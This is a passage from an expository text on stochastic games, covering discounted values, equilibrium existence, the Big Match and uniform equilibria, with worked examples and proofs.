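A function that shrinks every distance by at least a fixed factor like this is a *contraction*, and a contraction has exactly one fixed point. Two fixed points at distance D would satisfy D ≤ (1 − s)D, which forces D = 0, so they must be the same point. A fixed point exists because each application of T changes the list by at most 1 − s times the previous change. The changes shrink geometrically, so the lists converge to a limit that T leaves unchanged.

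After t applications starting from zero, the error is at most (1 − s)ᵗM/s. In the example s is 1/2, so the error must at least halve each time. It falls by a factor of about ten because, under optimal play, the players land on Top and Left only 19% of the time, and play then continues only half the time. The guarantee is much weaker when s is small. Cutting the error bound by a factor of ten takes about 230 applications when s = 0.01 and more than two billion when s is one in a billion. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (2026) gives a method that avoids this slowdown, with a running time only slightly worse than polynomial in the length of the game's description.

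### From the numbers to a strategy

So far v is only the solution of an equation. To show that it is the value of the game, suppose player 1 uses, in every state, an optimal (possibly randomised) action from the matrix game with promises v. In the example, player 1 then plays Top with probability (5 − √17)/2 ≈ 0.438 at every stage.

Player 1's expected payoff at this stage plus the expected worth of the next state is then at least the worth of the current state, whatever has happened before and whatever player 2 does now. Combining these inequalities over the first t stages shows that player 1's expected payoff over those stages, plus the expected worth of the state reached after them, is at least v(z₁), where z₁ is the starting state.

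In the actual game, however, player 1 receives the payoffs from the remaining stages, not the value of the last state. Here the proof uses stopping a second time. Play continues after t stages with probability at most (1 − s)ᵗ, so the expected contributions of that value and of all later payoffs are each at most (1 − s)ᵗM/s. Both vanish as t grows, so player 1 secures v(z₁) against every strategy of player 2, including strategies that use the whole history. The same argument for player 2 completes the proof.

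We can check this in the example. If player 2 always chooses Right, play stops at once and player 1 earns 1 − 0.438 = 0.562 on average. If player 2 always chooses Left, the expected total W satisfies W = 0.438(1 + W/2), so W is also 0.562.

Small errors in the one-stage games can accumulate, though. In *Discounted Stochastic Games*, Sorin shows that if player 1's action in each state is within ε of optimal for that state's matrix game, the resulting stationary strategy is within ε/s of optimal overall. With s = 0.01, an error of 0.001 per stage can leave the strategy up to 0.1 short of optimal.

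### Rational data, irrational value

Every number in the example's description is 0, 1 or 1/2, but the value contains √17. An ordinary matrix game with rational data can't have an irrational value, because its solution comes from linear equations. In the stochastic game, the unknown value v is multiplied by the unknown probability x, so the equation is quadratic. Vrieze gives another example, a discounted game with rational data and s = 1/5 whose value is √8/5. The product of unknowns disappears if only one player's actions affect where play goes next, as when an inspector decides which site to visit and a smuggler only guesses. A discounted zero-sum game of this kind has a rational solution if its data are rational.

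In *Zero-Sum Stochastic Games over the Field of Real Algebraic Numbers*, Avrachenkov, Ejov and colleagues construct polynomials whose roots include the game's values, even when these are irrational. They also give a way to check whether a game with rational data has rational values.

### Several players whose interests are not opposed

Shapley's operator T requires each one-stage game to have a value. When payoffs are not zero-sum, a one-stage game may have several equilibria with different payoffs, so it is unclear what T should return.

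If both players earn the 1s in the example, instead of player 2 paying them, the players want to coordinate, and the game has three stationary equilibria.

| Stationary equilibrium | Equation for the continuation value | Expected total for each player |
|---|---|---|
| Always Top and Left | v = 1 + v/2 | 2 |
| Always Bottom and Right | v = 1 | 1 |
| Top and Left each with probability 0.438 | v = (2 + v)/(4 + v) | 0.56 |

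The last row has the same equation and probabilities as the zero-sum game, but it is now the worst of three solutions. Other equilibria are not stationary, such as Top and Left at stage 1 followed by Bottom and Right at stage 2, which gives a payoff of 1.5.

A rule for picking one equilibrium, such as the best one, would make T a function again, but not necessarily a contraction. Suppose the rule picks Top and Left whenever they form an equilibrium. As the promise v falls towards −2, the payoff from Top and Left falls to 0. Just below −2, only Bottom and Right form an equilibrium, so the selected payoff jumps to 1. Because of this jump, T is not continuous and therefore not a contraction.

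Two papers published back to back in the same journal in 1964 avoided this problem. In *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game* (1964), Fink looked for the equilibrium among strategies instead of payoffs. The proof starts with an arbitrary profile x of stationary strategies, one for each player.

1. Keep everyone except one player to x. That player now faces a planning problem with no opponent who reacts. Discounting makes the one-player version of T a contraction, so there is exactly one list of best achievable payoffs.
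2. For each player and state, collect all the randomised actions that achieve these best payoffs. Call the set of profiles built from them φ(x). It is never empty, and a mixture of two best actions is again a best action, so the set has no gaps.
3. Show that φ has no missing limits: if y is a best reply to x all along a sequence, and both converge, the limit of y is a best reply to the limit of x. This holds because the best achievable payoffs change continuously with x.
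4. Apply Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which covers exactly such set-valued maps on a closed, bounded, convex set. Some x must belong to its own φ(x). Every player is then making a best reply to all the others.

Step 1 still uses the contraction, but the step that produces the equilibrium uses Kakutani's theorem instead. Sorin, presenting a similar proof, notes that the fixed point is now in the space of strategies and not in the space of payoffs. Chaining the stages together as before shows that no player can gain from a history-dependent strategy either.

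In the coordination game, player 1's best reply is always Bottom if player 2 plays Left with probability below 0.438, and always Top if that probability is above 0.438. At exactly 0.438, both are best replies, as is every mixture of them, so the graph of player 1's best replies has no gap there. Player 2's best replies follow the same pattern, and the two graphs intersect at three points. Kakutani's theorem guarantees at least one intersection, but it doesn't limit how many there are or provide a procedure that converges to one.

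Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, proved a version closer to Shapley's original model. Payments accumulate, and at each stage play stops with probability at least p⁰ > 0 whatever the players do. If no stage payoff exceeds N in absolute value, all expected totals lie between −N/p⁰ and N/p⁰. Takahashi searches for payoffs in that range and strategies simultaneously. Players may have infinitely many actions if the action sets are compact (roughly, bounded and including their limits) and payoffs and transitions vary continuously with the actions. Fink's version allows each player a different discount factor.

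The theorem guarantees little about how good the equilibrium is. With one state and a fixed stopping probability, the stationary equilibria are exactly those that repeat one equilibrium of the one-shot game at every stage, as Hansen and Nie (2025) note in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information Stochastic Games*. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the only stationary equilibrium is therefore constant defection. Grim is not stationary because its actions depend on whether anyone has already defected.

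Players may also have to randomise, even when they never move at the same time. In a turn-based zero-sum game, each player has an optimal stationary strategy that never randomises. But Hansen and Nie cite a two-player game by Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, with one state and two actions per player, whose only stationary equilibrium is mixed. Economists and computer scientists often call a stationary equilibrium a *Markov perfect equilibrium*, as in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*. Finding one is believed to be hard in general.

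### What fails when play may never stop

The proofs need the stopping probability to stay above some fixed positive number. With finitely many states and actions, this holds whenever every stopping probability is positive, because the smallest of finitely many positive numbers is positive. With infinitely many states, the stopping probabilities can all be positive and still get arbitrarily close to zero. For example, if play moves through states 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stops in state k with probability 1/(k + 1)², then every stage may be the last, but the chance that play never stops is (3/4)(8/9)(15/16)… = 1/2. At a payoff of 1 per stage, the expected total is therefore infinite.

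If s = 0, the factor 1 − s in Shapley's inequality becomes 1, so T still never increases distances but needn't shrink them. *Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration for deterministic discounted and mean-payoff games played on any graph* (2026) notes that such a function may have no fixed point, one or many, and that iterating it may not lead to any of them. For example, a single state that pays 1 forever gives v = 1 + v, which has no solution, while one that pays 0 forever gives v = v, which every number solves. In the Big Match, a two-player game scored by the long-run average, every number from 0 to 1 solves the corresponding equation.

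Even a unique and correct solution may not yield a good strategy. In Renault's game with Top and Bottom, scored by the long-run average, a single payoff of 0 from Top and Left has no effect on the average, so that cell is worth v, and the matrix has the rows (v, 1) and (1, 0). For v up to 1, its value is 1/(2 − v). Iteration from 0 gives 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, which converges to the correct value, 1, but more slowly than the geometric rate of a contraction. At v = 1 the rows are (1, 1) and (1, 0), and player 1's only optimal action is Top. But a player who always chooses Top earns 0 forever if player 2 always chooses Left. Top looks optimal at every stage because the future is valued at 1, but player 1 never receives that 1. With a positive stopping probability, the weight on the future value would shrink to zero over successive stages, but here it stays at 1.

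Fink's proof relies on continuity, which can fail for long-run average payoffs. Vrieze points out that these payoffs can jump under tiny changes of stationary strategies, whereas discounted payoffs cannot. In the same game, if player 2 always chooses Left, player 1's long-run average is 1 for any probability of Top below 1, and 0 when that probability is exactly 1. With s = 0.01, player 1's discounted score against Left falls steeply but continuously from 0.50 to 0 as the probability of Top rises from 0.99 to 1. Without continuity, a limit of best replies need not be a best reply, so Kakutani's theorem no longer applies.

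The theorem itself fails in these cases, not just its proofs. Renault's game has no exact equilibrium, and some other games have exact equilibria but no stationary ones. *A Stay-in-a-Set Game without a Stationary Equilibrium* (2019) constructs a finite turn-based game in which each of two players wants play to stay forever in their own set of states. Secchi and Sudderth had proved that every finite game of this type has a Nash equilibrium if the players share one bit of memory per player, which is enough to record who has already lost. The 2019 game shows that players sometimes need this memory for an exact equilibrium, although the game has a stationary ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0.

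### Infinitely many states

A game with countably many states still has a stationary equilibrium if payoffs are bounded and players discount. Sorin keeps the first n states, replaces the others with one absorbing state that pays 0, and takes a stationary equilibrium of this finite game. As n grows, a subsequence of these equilibria converges to a stationary equilibrium of the full game. States far down the list matter less and less, because play takes time to reach them or reaches them only with small probability.

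With a continuum of states, the fixed-point argument fails even though the players discount. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1 and two players coordinate by cutting the interval into thin slices. They play Top and Left on the even slices and Bottom and Right on the odd ones, so they always match. As the slices get thinner, each player's behaviour near any given state approaches a fair coin toss. But in the limit the two coin tosses are independent, so the players match only half the time. The payoff therefore jumps in the limit, which violates the continuity that the fixed-point argument requires.

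Levy and McLennan constructed a discounted game that has no stationary Nash equilibrium, as *On approximate and weak correlated equilibria in constrained discounted stochastic games* (2022) recounts. The game has eight players, finitely many actions and the interval from 0 to 1 as its state space. Equilibria exist much more widely when strategies can depend on more than the current state. Mertens and Parthasarathy, in *Equilibria for Discounted Stochastic Games* (2003), proved that such equilibria exist on general state spaces, with an argument based on backward induction.

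Stationary equilibria do exist under extra conditions on the transitions. *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (He and Sun, 2013) proves existence under a condition that holds, roughly speaking, when each new state contains some noise that the previous state and actions do not influence. Players can then use this noise to coordinate, much as they used the thin slices. The condition covers several earlier results as special cases, including existence for games with finitely many actions in which the next state does not depend on the current one.

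## Can one strategy do well in a zero-sum game however long it lasts?

In Renault's game with Top and Bottom, player 1 can do well whenever the game is long enough by playing Top with probability 0.99 at every stage. Removing one star from that game makes the problem much harder. The resulting game, which Gillette introduced in 1957, is known as the *Big Match*.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 1 |
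| **Bottom** | 1* | 0* |

If the players choose Top and Right, player 1 still gets a payoff of 1, but only for that stage, and play continues. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2023), in *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory*, describe the Big Match as a guessing game. At each stage player 1 hides one or two pebbles, player 2 guesses how many, and player 1 wins if the guess is wrong. If player 1 hides two pebbles (Top), play continues to the next stage. The first time player 1 hides one pebble (Bottom), the result of that stage is repeated forever.

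### Why player 1 needs to know the length

Player 2 can toss a fair coin at each stage to choose between Left and Right. Player 1's expected payoff is then 1/2 at every stage, whatever player 1 does, so the value cannot exceed 1/2.

If play stops with a known probability s after each stage, player 1 can secure 1/2. Let v be the value of the discounted game. In Shapley's one-stage game, Top is worth (1 − s)v against Left and s + (1 − s)v against Right, while Bottom is worth 1 and 0. Suppose v = 1/2 and player 1 chooses Bottom with probability y. Against Right, player 1 gets

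(1 − y)(s + (1 − s)/2) = (1 − y)(1 + s)/2,

which equals 1/2 when y = s/(1 + s). Against Left, the same y gives (1 − y)(1 − s)/2 + y, which is also 1/2. So the value is 1/2 for every s, and player 1 chooses Bottom with probability s/(1 + s). In a game of exactly n stages the value is again 1/2, and player 1 chooses Bottom with probability 1/(k + 1) when k stages remain.

Both recipes depend on the game's length. With s = 0.01, player 1 chooses Bottom with probability 1/101 at every stage. If the game goes on much longer than expected and player 2 always chooses Right, player 1 earns 1 at each stage until first choosing Bottom, and 0 from then on. The expected total is at most 100, so the expected average over 10,000 stages is at most 0.01.

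In the endless game, every stationary strategy of player 1 has this problem and guarantees only 0. If the probability of Bottom is positive, however small, player 2 always chooses Right, and play ends up at 0* with certainty. If that probability is zero, player 2 always chooses Left, and player 1 earns 0 at every stage. In Renault's game, by contrast, Right was a poor reply to Top because it gave player 1 a payoff of 1 forever.

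Letting the probabilities depend on the stage number doesn't help. Such a Markov strategy fixes in advance the chance that player 1 first chooses Bottom at stage 1, at stage 2, and so on. These chances add up to at most one, so the chances after some stage N add up to less than ε. Player 2 can choose Right up to stage N and Left from then on. If player 1 chooses Bottom by stage N, play reaches 0*. After stage N, the chance that player 1 first chooses Bottom is below ε, and Top gives a payoff of 0 against Left, so the expected long-run average is less than ε.

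This reply works because player 2 changes how they play at the right time. Against an opponent who uses the same probabilities at every stage, player 1 could toss a coin once, choosing Bottom immediately on heads and Top forever on tails. If player 2 chooses Left with probability q, this gives q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) studies this easier problem. It shows that if player 2 has one extra action in the Big Match, Markov strategies fail even against stationary opponents, although a device with two internal states is enough.

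### Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy

Blackwell and Ferguson found in 1968 that player 1 can get close to 1/2 by keeping a record of player 2's choices. Let m be the number of times player 2 has chosen Right minus the number of times player 2 has chosen Left, and let M be a positive whole number that player 1 picks at the start. While the game is open, player 1 chooses Bottom with probability

1/(m + M + 1)².

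With M = 9, this probability starts at 1/100. It rises to 1/25 when Left is five ahead and to 1 when Left is nine ahead, and falls to 1/400 when Right is ten ahead. Player 1 is therefore more likely to gamble on Bottom when player 2 has often chosen Left, the column in which Bottom wins. Player 1 has less reason to gamble when player 2 has often chosen Right, because Top has then yielded good payoffs.

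For M = 9, here is how the strategy does in the long run against some simple opponents.

| Player 2's choices | What happens | Player 1's expected long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| Always Left | Player 1 chooses Bottom by stage 10 and wins | 1 |
| Always Right | With probability 0.9, player 1 never chooses Bottom | 0.9 |
| A fair coin toss at each stage | Every stage is worth 1/2 on average | 0.5 |
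| Right, Left, Right, Left, … | Player 1 eventually chooses Bottom and wins with probability 0.45 | 0.45 |

No opponent can do better than the last one in the long run. Renault proves that, against every strategy of player 2 and for every n, the expected n-stage average is at least

M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2n).

The proof deals separately with the payoffs before player 1 chooses Bottom and with the outcome of that choice. Before that choice, player 1 earns 1 for every Right and 0 for every Left. The game cannot stay open once Left is M ahead, because player 1 then chooses Bottom for certain. So these payoffs add up to at least half the number of open stages, minus M/2. Dividing M/2 by n gives the term M/(2n).

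For the gamble, count an open game as worth 1/2, and let g(M) = M/(2(M + 1)) be the amount that player 1 wants to secure. After a Right, the rest of the strategy is the same as if player 1 had started with M + 1, and after a Left, the same as if player 1 had started with M − 1. With M = 9, the target is g(9) = 0.45, and the first choice gives

- against Right: 0.99 · g(10) = 0.99 · 10/22 = 0.45;
- against Left: 0.01 · 1 + 0.99 · g(8) = 0.01 + 0.99 · 8/18 = 0.45.

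The same calculation works for every M. The square in the formula makes the expected worth exactly equal under player 2's two choices, so player 2 can't push it below the target with either one, whatever M is.

A larger M brings the guarantee closer to 1/2 but takes more stages to do so. After 100 stages the bound is 0.405 for M = 9 and 0 for M = 99. After 10,000 stages it is about 0.45 for M = 9 and 0.49 for M = 99. By choosing M large enough, player 1 can secure any amount below 1/2 in all sufficiently long games, so the uniform value of the Big Match is 1/2.

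No strategy secures exactly 1/2 in the endless game, for much the same reason that none secures exactly 1 in Renault's game. Player 2 can choose Left until the first stage at which player 1 might choose Bottom, choose Right at that stage, and then use a fair coin to choose between Left and Right at every later stage. If player 1 chooses Bottom at that stage with probability p, the expected long-run average is (1 − p)/2. If no such stage comes, the average is 0.

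Player 1 should take past payoffs into account when one strategy has to work for many horizons. As long as the game is open, the same actions and payoffs are available whatever has happened, but Neyman explains in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* why the usual advice to ignore sunk costs does not apply here. A run of good payoffs protects the average if the game ends soon, so player 1 can turn to the possibility that it will be long. After a run of bad payoffs, player 1 has to attend to the short horizons again.

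Blackwell and Ferguson's record can take more and more values as play continues. Hansen and colleagues show that a clock and a two-state memory are enough for an ε-optimal strategy, one that guarantees player 1 at least the value minus ε. Their strategy divides the game into longer and longer blocks and tests how often player 2 chooses each action within a block. With a finite memory, player 1 needs both a clock and random changes to the memory. If either is missing, player 1 cannot guarantee more than 0.

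### From the Big Match to every finite game

The Big Match has only one state that play can leave, so the state changes at most once. Kohlberg proved in 1974 that all games of this kind, called *absorbing games*, have a value. He identified the value through the derivative of Shapley's operator, according to *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (Attia and Oliu-Barton, 2019).

The Big Match shows how this works. If v is a guess at the value of the open state and T is Shapley's operator for the discounted game, then

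T(v) − v = s(1 − 2v)/(1 + s).

At s = 0 the right-hand side is zero for every guess v, so the equation does not determine the value. But dividing by s and then letting s go to zero leaves 1 − 2v, which is positive for guesses below 1/2 and negative for guesses above it, so the value is 1/2.

With several states that play can leave and return to, even the existence of a limit is not obvious. The discounted values might keep oscillating as s goes to zero. Bewley and Kohlberg ruled this out in 1976. For a given s, the statement "these stationary strategies are optimal and these numbers are the values" amounts to finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities in s, the action probabilities and the values. The Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, a result from algebra, allows one to eliminate the action probabilities and still have finitely many polynomial conditions on s and the values. Near s = 0,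 each value is therefore a power series in some fractional power of s. For Renault's game, it is

1/(1 + √s) = 1 − √s + s − s√s + …

A bounded function of this form converges as s goes to zero, and the total distance it moves is finite, however many steps s takes on the way down. This finite total movement implies that the values of the n-stage games converge to the same limit. The n-stage values can be less regular, however. Bewley and Kohlberg found a game in which they shrink like (ln n)/n, which is not a power series in any fractional power of 1/n.

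But these limits describe only what players can secure when they know s or n. In the Big Match the value is 1/2 for every s and n, so convergence is trivial, but finding one strategy that does well in all long games is still hard.

Mertens and Neyman solved this problem for all finite games in 1981, and *Stochastic games have a value* (Mertens and Neyman, 1982) summarises the result. Every two-player zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and actions has a uniform value if both players see the current state and all past states and actions. When play starts in state z, the uniform value is v(z), the limit of the discounted values. For every ε > 0, the strategies that secure this value to within ε in all sufficiently long games also work in the endless game. Player 1's strategy secures at least v(z) − ε even when the score is the lower limit of the average payoffs, and player 2's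 strategy holds player 1 to at most v(z) + ε even when the score is the upper limit.

Neyman and Sorin's result on uncertain durations therefore applies to all these games. An earlier thesis by Monash contains a weaker result, in which the required number of stages may depend on the opponent's strategy.

*Constant Payoff Property in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with a Finite Horizon* (2024) notes that when both players use such strategies in a sufficiently long game, player 1's expected average payoff is already close to the value after any fixed fraction of the game.

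The theorem does not guarantee exactly optimal strategies, and neither Renault's game nor the Big Match has them. Unlike Shapley's theorem for discounted games, it also depends on what the players observe about past play. In the Big Match, if player 1 could not see player 2's choices or the payoffs, player 1 would have only Markov strategies, which guarantee no more than the lowest payoff. The theorem also does not cover games in which the players cannot see the state.

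### How the general strategy works

In Mertens and Neyman's strategy, the player keeps a notional stopping probability s and changes it during play. At each stage the player uses the optimal stationary strategy for the discounted game that stops with probability s after every stage. The player lowers s after good payoffs, which makes play more patient, and raises it after bad ones. This description follows Renault's version, in which s changes after every stage. In the original version, the player changes s only at the end of a block of stages, and the blocks get longer as s falls.

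Let all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Player 1 keeps an account a, which starts at some high level a₁. After each stage, player 1 updates it to

a + (payoff) − (discounted value of the new state at the current s) + 4ε,

or to a₁ if this number is lower. A fixed decreasing function converts the account into the next s. Hence s can fall towards zero but never rises above its starting level.

Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy is close to a special case. Its account is m + M + 1, which goes up by 1 after a Right and down by 1 after a Left. The optimal probability of Bottom is s/(1 + s), roughly s when s is small, so choosing Bottom with probability 1/a² amounts to using s ≈ 1/a².

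To see why the method works, call the discounted value of a state its worth. Because player 1 plays optimally for the current s, the expected value of

s · (payoff) + (1 − s) · (worth of the next state)

is at least the worth of the current state. The worth can fall from one stage to the next, but on average by no more than s times the amount by which the payoff exceeds the worth of the next state. In other words, player 1 may give up some future prospects for a good payoff now, but only at a rate of s per unit.

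The account records this excess. As it rises, s falls, and each further unit of excess costs less. With s = 1/a², raising the account from 10 to infinity costs at most about

∫ da/a² (from 10 to ∞) = 1/10

of the worth. If bad payoffs bring the account back down, the worth recovers on average by about the same amount. Starting with a higher account makes the largest possible loss as small as desired. In Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy, the account moves by twice the excess payoff, which halves the loss to 1/(2(M + 1)). This is exactly the gap between 1/2 and the long-run guarantee.

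So the expected worth of the current state stays close to the value of the game. The proof must still show that the average payoff does not fall far below the average worth. Because the account never ends below its starting level, the average payoff would be at least the average worth minus 4ε if the lower limit a₁ never applied. At stages where the limit does apply, player 1 may lose up to 1 more, but these stages are rare. The extra 4ε in the update makes the expected worth, after a correction for the account's level, rise by at least 2εs per stage. The worth cannot exceed 1, so the expected sum of the values of s is at most 1/ε. Each stage at the lower limit adds the starting value s₁ to this sum, so the expected number of such stages is at most 1/(εs₁), however long the game lasts. For ε = 0.01 and s₁ = 0.0001, the bound is a million stages. That number is negligible in an endless game,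 but a finite game may have to be very long before the guarantee applies. Adding the errors, Renault obtains an expected average payoff of at least v(z) − 8ε in all sufficiently long games.

Changing s also changes the worth of every state, and these changes could add up over an endless game. By Bewley and Kohlberg's result, however, the discounted values move only a finite total distance as s goes to zero. One can therefore choose the function that converts the account into s so that each change in worth is at most εs, which is small enough for the extra 4ε to cover. *Uniform Value for Recursive Games with Compact Actions* (2016) covers some games with infinitely many actions by using a more general form of Mertens and Neyman's theorem, in which other suitable functions of s replace the discounted values.

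### When stationary strategies are enough

Simpler arguments are enough for many games. Blackwell showed in 1962 that, with only one player, some stationary strategy without randomisation is optimal for every sufficiently small s. The discounted payoff of each such strategy is a ratio of two polynomials in s. Two different ratios can cross only finitely many times, and there are finitely many strategies, so their ranking stops changing once s is small enough. The optimal strategy for small s may still be slightly worse than the best plan for a known number of stages. In one of Renault's examples, the best plan alternates between two states and leaves them three or four stages before the end. But the total loss stays below a fixed bound, however long the game lasts.

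The same reasoning applies to two-player zero-sum games with *perfect information*, in which at most one player has a choice in each state. In the discounted versions of these games, neither player needs to randomise, so there are again only finitely many strategies to compare. Liggett and Lippman proved in 1969 that both players in these games have optimal stationary strategies for the long-run average.

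Hoffman and Karp had proved this in 1966 for *irreducible* games. Such a game has a set of states that play eventually enters and never leaves, and play keeps returning to every state in the set, whichever stationary strategies the players use. An example is a game in which every state has at least a 1% chance of coming next, whatever the players do. In an irreducible game, no single action can have permanent consequences the way Bottom does in the Big Match. Small changes in a stationary strategy therefore change the long-run average only slightly, so the jumps that ruled out Fink's argument for endless games do not occur.

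Stationary strategies are also enough when one player alone controls the transitions, as in the example of the inspector and the smuggler. The Big Match does not quite meet this condition, because player 1 alone decides when play leaves the open state, but player 2's action helps determine where it goes.

Stationary strategies have a further advantage if the score can ignore the early part of the game. *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges* (Neyman, 2026) considers scoring rules that assign weights to sets of stages and keep a set's weight the same when all its stages move one place later. The long-run average can be extended to a rule of this kind. Other such rules put all the weight on longer and longer windows of stages, with the windows spaced so far apart that together they make up a negligible share of the game.

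This is dangerous for player 1 in the Big Match. Suppose player 2 chooses Left with probability 0.01 at each stage. Each time player 1 tries Bottom, the chance of winning is only 1%. Runs of Lefts of every length will still occur by chance, and if only such runs count, Top earns nothing either. Neyman constructs a single scoring rule, fixed before the game starts, under which player 1 cannot guarantee any positive amount and player 2 cannot guarantee holding player 1 below 1/2. The Big Match therefore has no value under this rule. (Neyman used ChatGPT and Claude for this work, and writes that comparable help from a person would have merited coauthorship.) By contrast, if both players have stationary strategies that are optimal for the long-run average, those strategies are optimal under every rule of this kind.

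## Do approximate equilibria exist when interests are not opposed and play may never end?

In a finite zero-sum game, the discounted values converge to the uniform value as s goes to zero. The analogous result can fail when the players' interests are not opposed. Fink's theorem still provides a stationary equilibrium for every s, but in a two-player game that Sorin published in 1986, the payoffs from these equilibria do not approach a uniform equilibrium payoff as s goes to zero.

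### Sorin's example

Each cell gives player 1's payoff first, and a star again means that the payoffs repeat forever.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| **Bottom** | (1, 0)* | (0, 2)* |

Player 1 has the same payoffs as in the Big Match. If the 2 were a 1, the payoffs in every cell would add up to 1, so the players' interests would be opposed.

Suppose first that play stops with probability s after each stage. In the stationary equilibrium, player 2 chooses each action with probability 1/2 and player 1 chooses Bottom with probability s/(2 + s). Each player is then indifferent between their two actions, and the payoffs are (1/2, 2/3) for every s.

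History-dependent strategies add no equilibrium payoffs. To see this for player 2, let M be player 2's highest equilibrium payoff, and let y be the probability of Bottom at the first stage of an equilibrium that gives player 2 M.

- Player 2 can't be certain to choose Left, because player 1 would choose Bottom and player 2 would then prefer Right.
- If player 2 were certain to choose Right, player 1 would choose Top. Player 2 would get nothing now and at most (1 − s)M later, which is less than M.
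- So player 2 chooses both columns with positive probability, and both must be worth M. Left is worth at most (1 − y)(s + (1 − s)M), which falls as y rises. Right is worth at most 2y + (1 − y)(1 − s)M, which rises with y. The smaller of the two bounds is highest where they cross, at y = s/(2 + s), and there M ≤ 2(s + (1 − s)M)/(2 + s). This simplifies to M ≤ 2/3.

Player 2 can also secure 2/3 by choosing Right with probability 1/3 at every stage, so player 2's payoff is exactly 2/3 in every equilibrium. A similar argument shows that player 1's payoff is exactly 1/2. Games with a known number of stages have the same equilibrium payoffs per stage.

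In the endless game, players who expected the game to stay open would deviate. Their payoffs at each stage would add up to 1, but player 1 can secure almost 1/2 and player 2 can secure 2/3, for a total of almost 7/6. So in an ε-equilibrium with small ε, player 1 almost certainly chooses Bottom at some point. The payoffs are then a weighted average of (1, 0) and (0, 2), or (a, 2 − 2a). Since neither player accepts less than they can secure, a must lie between 1/2 and 2/3.

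All these payoffs are possible. Player 2 chooses Left with probability a at each stage, and player 1 chooses Bottom with a tiny probability β. Bottom gives player 1 an expected payoff of a, and waiting gives 1 − a per stage, which is no better. Player 2 would prefer to be choosing Right when player 1 chooses Bottom, but that takes 1/β stages on average, and in the meantime player 1 counts player 2's choices. If the share of Left strays too far from a, player 1 switches to a strategy that holds player 2 to about 2/3, which is no more than the 2 − 2a that player 2 would have received by not deviating.

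The uniform equilibrium payoffs form a line segment from (1/2, 1) to (2/3, 2/3), and the limit of the discounted equilibrium payoffs, (1/2, 2/3), isn't on it. In the discounted game, the time player 1 waits before choosing Bottom grows in exact proportion to player 1's patience. So however small s is, two thirds of the total weight falls on stages before player 1 chooses Bottom, where the players average (1/2, 1/2). The remaining third falls on the outcome of Bottom, where they average (1/2, 1).

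The strategies with a = 1/2 are also an ε-equilibrium of the discounted game once s is much smaller than β, and they give payoffs of about (1/2, 1). A very long game therefore has approximate equilibria like those of the endless game, but no exact equilibria close to them. Similarly, the prisoner's dilemma with exactly 1,000 rounds had cooperative 0.002-equilibria but no cooperative exact ones.

### Threats and tests

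Uniform equilibria usually combine a plan with a threat that if one player departs from it, all the others will punish that player. At worst, they can hold the player to the *minmax level*, the lowest payoff they can force on a player who responds as well as possible.

Thuijsman and Raghavan proved in 1997 that this is enough for any number of players in games with perfect information. Each player starts with a stationary strategy that never randomises and secures the player's own minmax level from every state. Because the planned actions are not random, the others can see any deviation, and they then hold the deviator to the minmax level of the next state. On average, this is no higher than the minmax level of the state where the player deviated, which the player was sure to get by following the plan.

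Players don't need threats in irreducible games, where no action has permanent consequences. Neyman cites a 1971 result by Sobel, which implies that strategies without memory are enough in these games. Fink's fixed-point argument works for them even when payoffs are long-run averages.

When players move simultaneously and randomise, a single action may not reveal whether someone has cheated. If a player is supposed to choose Left half the time, one Right is consistent with the plan, so the other player needs a statistical test over many stages, as in Sorin's game. Vrieze and Thuijsman proved in 1989 that every two-player absorbing game has a uniform equilibrium payoff.

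In 2000 Vieille extended this to every finite two-player game, in two papers. The first reduces the problem to *recursive* games, in which players earn nothing until play reaches an absorbing state. Roughly speaking, the players can sometimes stay within a group of states forever and average at least as much as they could secure by leaving. Threats then support those averages, so Vieille replaces the group with an absorbing state that has the same payoffs. In the recursive game that remains, one player gets a positive payoff in every absorbing state and can make sure of reaching one by using all available actions with positive probability.

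The second paper finds equilibria in these recursive games. Players may have to leave a group of states through rare actions, and the division of payoffs depends on how often they use each action. A player's opponent checks these frequencies to make sure the player keeps to them, as player 1 does in Sorin's game.

### Three players who take turns

The difficulty already appears in three-player *quitting games*. At each stage, every player either continues or quits. The game ends as soon as at least one player quits, and the payoffs depend on which players quit at that stage. If nobody ever quits, everyone gets 0. Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze studied a three-player example in 1997.

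| Who quits | Payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|
| Player 1 alone | 1, 3, 0 |
| Player 2 alone | 0, 1, 3 |
| Player 3 alone | 3, 0, 1 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Players 1 and 3 | 0, 1, 1 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 |

The three players sit in a circle, and the rules are the same for each of them. If one player quits alone, that player gets 1, the next player in the circle gets 3, and the third gets 0.

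No stationary equilibrium exists. If nobody quits, anyone can gain by quitting. If only player 1 ever quits, player 3 gets 0 and could get 1 by quitting. If two players quit with positive probability, one of them would get 3 by waiting for the other. That leaves the case in which all three quit, with positive probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. Quitting gives player 1 an expected payoff of 1 − p₃. Waiting for somebody else to quit gives

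(3p₃ − 2p₂p₃)/(p₂ + p₃ − p₂p₃).

Quitting is at least as good for player 1 only if p₂(1 + p₃²) ≥ p₃(2 + p₃), which requires p₂ > p₃. By the same reasoning, player 2 is willing to quit only if p₃ > p₁, and player 3 only if p₁ > p₂. These three conditions cannot all hold.

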